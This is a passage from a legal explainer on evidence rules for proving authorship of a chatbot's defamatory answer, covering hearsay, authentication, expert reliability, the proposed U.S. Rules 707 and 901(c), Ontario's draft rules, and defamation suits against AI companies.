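Some records also raise a hearsay problem. Under the federal rules only a person can make a hearsay statement, so courts generally don't treat a server's automatic records of times and account numbers as hearsay. The accusation isn't hearsay either, because the accountant is offering it to show that the chatbot made it, not that it is true. But an engineer's note that a new version went live on 9 March is hearsay if someone uses it to prove which version was running on the 10th. The business-records exception, Rule 803(6), would let the note in if the company's staff routinely made such notes at the time, from first-hand knowledge, and nothing suggested that the note was untrustworthy.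 A letter that the company wrote after the accountant complained wouldn't normally qualify, because it was written for the dispute, so the engineer would probably have to testify.

A related exception, Rule 803(7), covers missing records. If the company regularly kept every conversation from March, it could use the absence of this one as evidence that it never took place. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the record would be missing even if the conversation had taken place, and the judge could refuse to admit its absence for that purpose.

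Written rulings on Rule 901(b)(9) are rare. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, found only 19 federal opinions, 12 civil and seven criminal, that discussed authentication under the rule between January 2020 and 1 April 2026. The court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two cases, and 13 of the opinions also mentioned authentication by a witness with knowledge. The search covered only opinions that cited the rule by number, so it would have missed cases in which nobody objected.

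The judges differed in how much explanation of the technology they required. A federal appeals court accepted a woman's testimony about an Apple AirTag she had used to track missing mail, although she didn't know how the device worked. But a Mississippi court found that certificates for data from a UPS truck weren't enough, because they didn't address the accuracy of the system. In a New York case, the government offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that someone had allegedly decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to approve them in advance, because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A provider's certificate should therefore explain how the logging system records an answer and why the record is accurate. The New York case was the only one of the 19 that involved AI, and none is a direct precedent for a disputed chatbot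 answer.

The essay also describes a dispute about whether the rule should exist. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal it because it is part of a rule about authenticity but requires proof of accuracy, which is a question of reliability. Furman's committee agreed that the rule was an odd fit but declined to remove it. The essay concludes that it should probably stay for now. Without it, ordinary computer records presented by a non-expert, which could include a chatbot's server log, might escape any check on their accuracy.

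### Whether the expert's method is reliable

Rule 702 would apply if the accountant called an expert to say who wrote the text. The accountant would have to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to this case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that a judge can consider: whether scientists have tested the method and published it for others to review, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. The list is flexible, and a method doesn't have to satisfy every factor.

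A reliable method can still produce weak evidence. A judge may well admit a properly measured likelihood ratio of 5, although it would rarely settle a case alone. A ratio of a million would be decisive if it were correct, but the judge could exclude it if the expert had only 300 test texts, which are too few to support that figure.

Re-prompting is easy to test, since the other side's expert can run the same prompts, but it has no established error rate for deciding who wrote an old text, and no agreed standard for choosing the prompts or defining a match. The judge might let an expert testify that today's chatbot produces the accusation in 12 of 100 runs, but exclude the opinion that it therefore produced it in March. That opinion would need evidence that the service hadn't changed since March in a way that mattered.

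Style analysis has the most published testing, and courts already know it as a way to identify human authors. But its error rates were measured on fixed lists of models, and they rise when the method encounters a new one. In a 2025 review of forensic linguistics and language models, George Mikros reports that AI-text detectors often wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and are vulnerable to deliberate evasion, which raises doubts about whether courts should admit their results. An expert who tested the method on short answers about named people, and on forum posts by human authors, would have a reasonable case for naming the model family, but naming the exact version would be much harder to justify.

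Watermark detection probably does best on error rates, because the expert can calculate a false-positive rate and check it on human-written texts. It also has a clear standard if the company fixes the key and threshold before the test. But if the company keeps the key secret and reports only "detected" or "not detected", the other side can't examine the score or find out whether this key produces unusually many false positives. The judge could allow the result only if the company lets an independent expert run the detector.

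Another expert can repeat the whole replay calculation, and researchers have measured how often runs with the same inputs fail to match on different hardware. Its use in court is probably too new to be called generally accepted, but the computing behind it is well understood. The opposing side would do better to challenge the inputs. The expert needs the right weights, prompt, settings and seed, and usually has only the company's word that they are the ones used on 10 March. If the company can't authenticate its log, the expert lacks the "sufficient facts or data" that Rule 702 requires, even if the calculation is exact.

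### An AI's opinion without an expert

Suppose the accountant can't afford an expert, so she testifies that she pasted the text into Claude Fable 5.2 and that it named the company as the developer. Rule 702 doesn't apply to her testimony because it governs expert witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin calls this a gap in the evidence rules. His example, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. No rule squarely prevents that testimony. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, so that courts could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

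Furman's committee proposed a new Rule 707 instead. It would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

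The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it could cover emails and data from a phone. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the aim but argued that the wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Others worried that the rule would let parties present AI evidence without an expert whom the other side could cross-examine.

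The sharpest disagreement was over whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the committee that parties weren't yet offering AI evidence without experts and that judges could deal with it under existing rules. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing it. She distinguished a plain copy of a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, from an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in those contents. Andrea Roth, a law professor, added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a non-expert without checking its reliability. Neither side showed how often this happens, but Owens and Roth have the better argument about the gap in the rules, because the department relies on judges choosing to impose a check that no rule clearly requires.

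On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and Furman reported this to the body above it for its meeting on 3 and 4 June. The committee had revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, drop the exemption for simple instruments and require advance notice to the other side. The revised draft also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

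A draft note with the revised rule lists points for judges to consider, including whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show from validation studies that the system's error rate is low. Under this draft, the accountant couldn't just report Fable 5.2's answer. She would normally need an expert to present tests of how often the model names the wrong developer for short accusations like this one.

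The committee planned to discuss the draft with technologists and trial lawyers at a conference that Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* dates to 15 October. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2029 even if the committee revives it, according to the essay on Rule 901(b)(9).

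### Claims that the evidence is a deepfake

The committee has also drafted a rule, 901(c), for evidence that one side says is a deepfake, a convincing fake made with generative AI. That side would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the item. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge, before the jury saw it, that it was more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than the usual one, under which a witness who says he recognises the people in a disputed video can be enough to get the video to the jury.

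Supporters of the draft argue that AI fakes are easy to make, hard to detect and very persuasive to jurors. They also point out that new rules take years to adopt. Opponents reply that courts have long dealt with forgeries, that presenting fake evidence is already a crime, and that a special rule might encourage unfounded accusations. Only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. The committee therefore didn't publish the draft for comment in May, and put it on the agenda for the autumn conference along with Rule 707.

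The draft covers text as well as video, but it might not help in a dispute like the accountant's, because it applies when someone says AI fabricated an item. Her opponents say a person typed the accusation and passed it off as an AI's answer, so the ordinary low threshold would still apply. If the company said the poster had used another AI to create a fake screenshot, the stricter test could apply. James Dever, who chairs the body above Furman's committee, asked why the draft should cover only AI fakes and not all alleged forgeries. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, answered that AI fakes are becoming much more common, and are easier to make and much harder to detect than traditional forgeries. When Furman later asked whether the rule should cover every kind of fake, Capra said this would change the law in many settled areas, including social media evidence.

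### Ontario's proposed rules

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers has sent Ontario's attorney general draft rules that would give judges more control over AI evidence in civil cases. If a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. If the court finds that a party offered material without disclosing that AI generated it, the material would be presumptively inadmissible.

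The draft doesn't give the other side an automatic right to see prompts, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. But a judge could refuse to admit the evidence without them. In Lauwers's example, asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues would get a materially different answer from asking it to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The prompts in the 3M case show why a judge might insist on disclosure.

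A court applying the presumption against undisclosed AI material would have to find that an AI produced the text, but need not identify which one. This is the broadest of the five claims about a text's source, so a court could exclude a text under this rule on evidence too weak to identify a provider or version.

### Lawsuits over what a chatbot wrote

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled on a false accusation much like the one against the accountant. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. It correctly summarised passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the complaint, it first responded that it couldn't open links, but then produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

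Riehl had seen the answers himself and testified about the exchange. OpenAI didn't base its defence on denying that ChatGPT had written the words. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he couldn't recover damages. The court based its reasoning partly on the warnings Riehl had received. The accountant has only the accusation, so even if she proved the chatbot wrote it, the court wouldn't know what warnings had come with it.

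Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Wolf River alleged that it had lost customers because the summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. Google responded publicly that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one. In the accountant's case, by contrast, the company suggests that somebody else wrote the text.

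*Starbuck v. Google* comes closer to a dispute about proof. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in Delaware in October 2025, alleging that Google's AI models had falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that he had misused developer tools to induce the models to make things up, and that he hadn't identified his prompts or anyone the answers had misled. Google was objecting to how he obtained the answers, not claiming that another source wrote them. Without the prompts, a court can't tell whether a model produced an accusation without being led to it, even when both sides agree which company's model produced the words.
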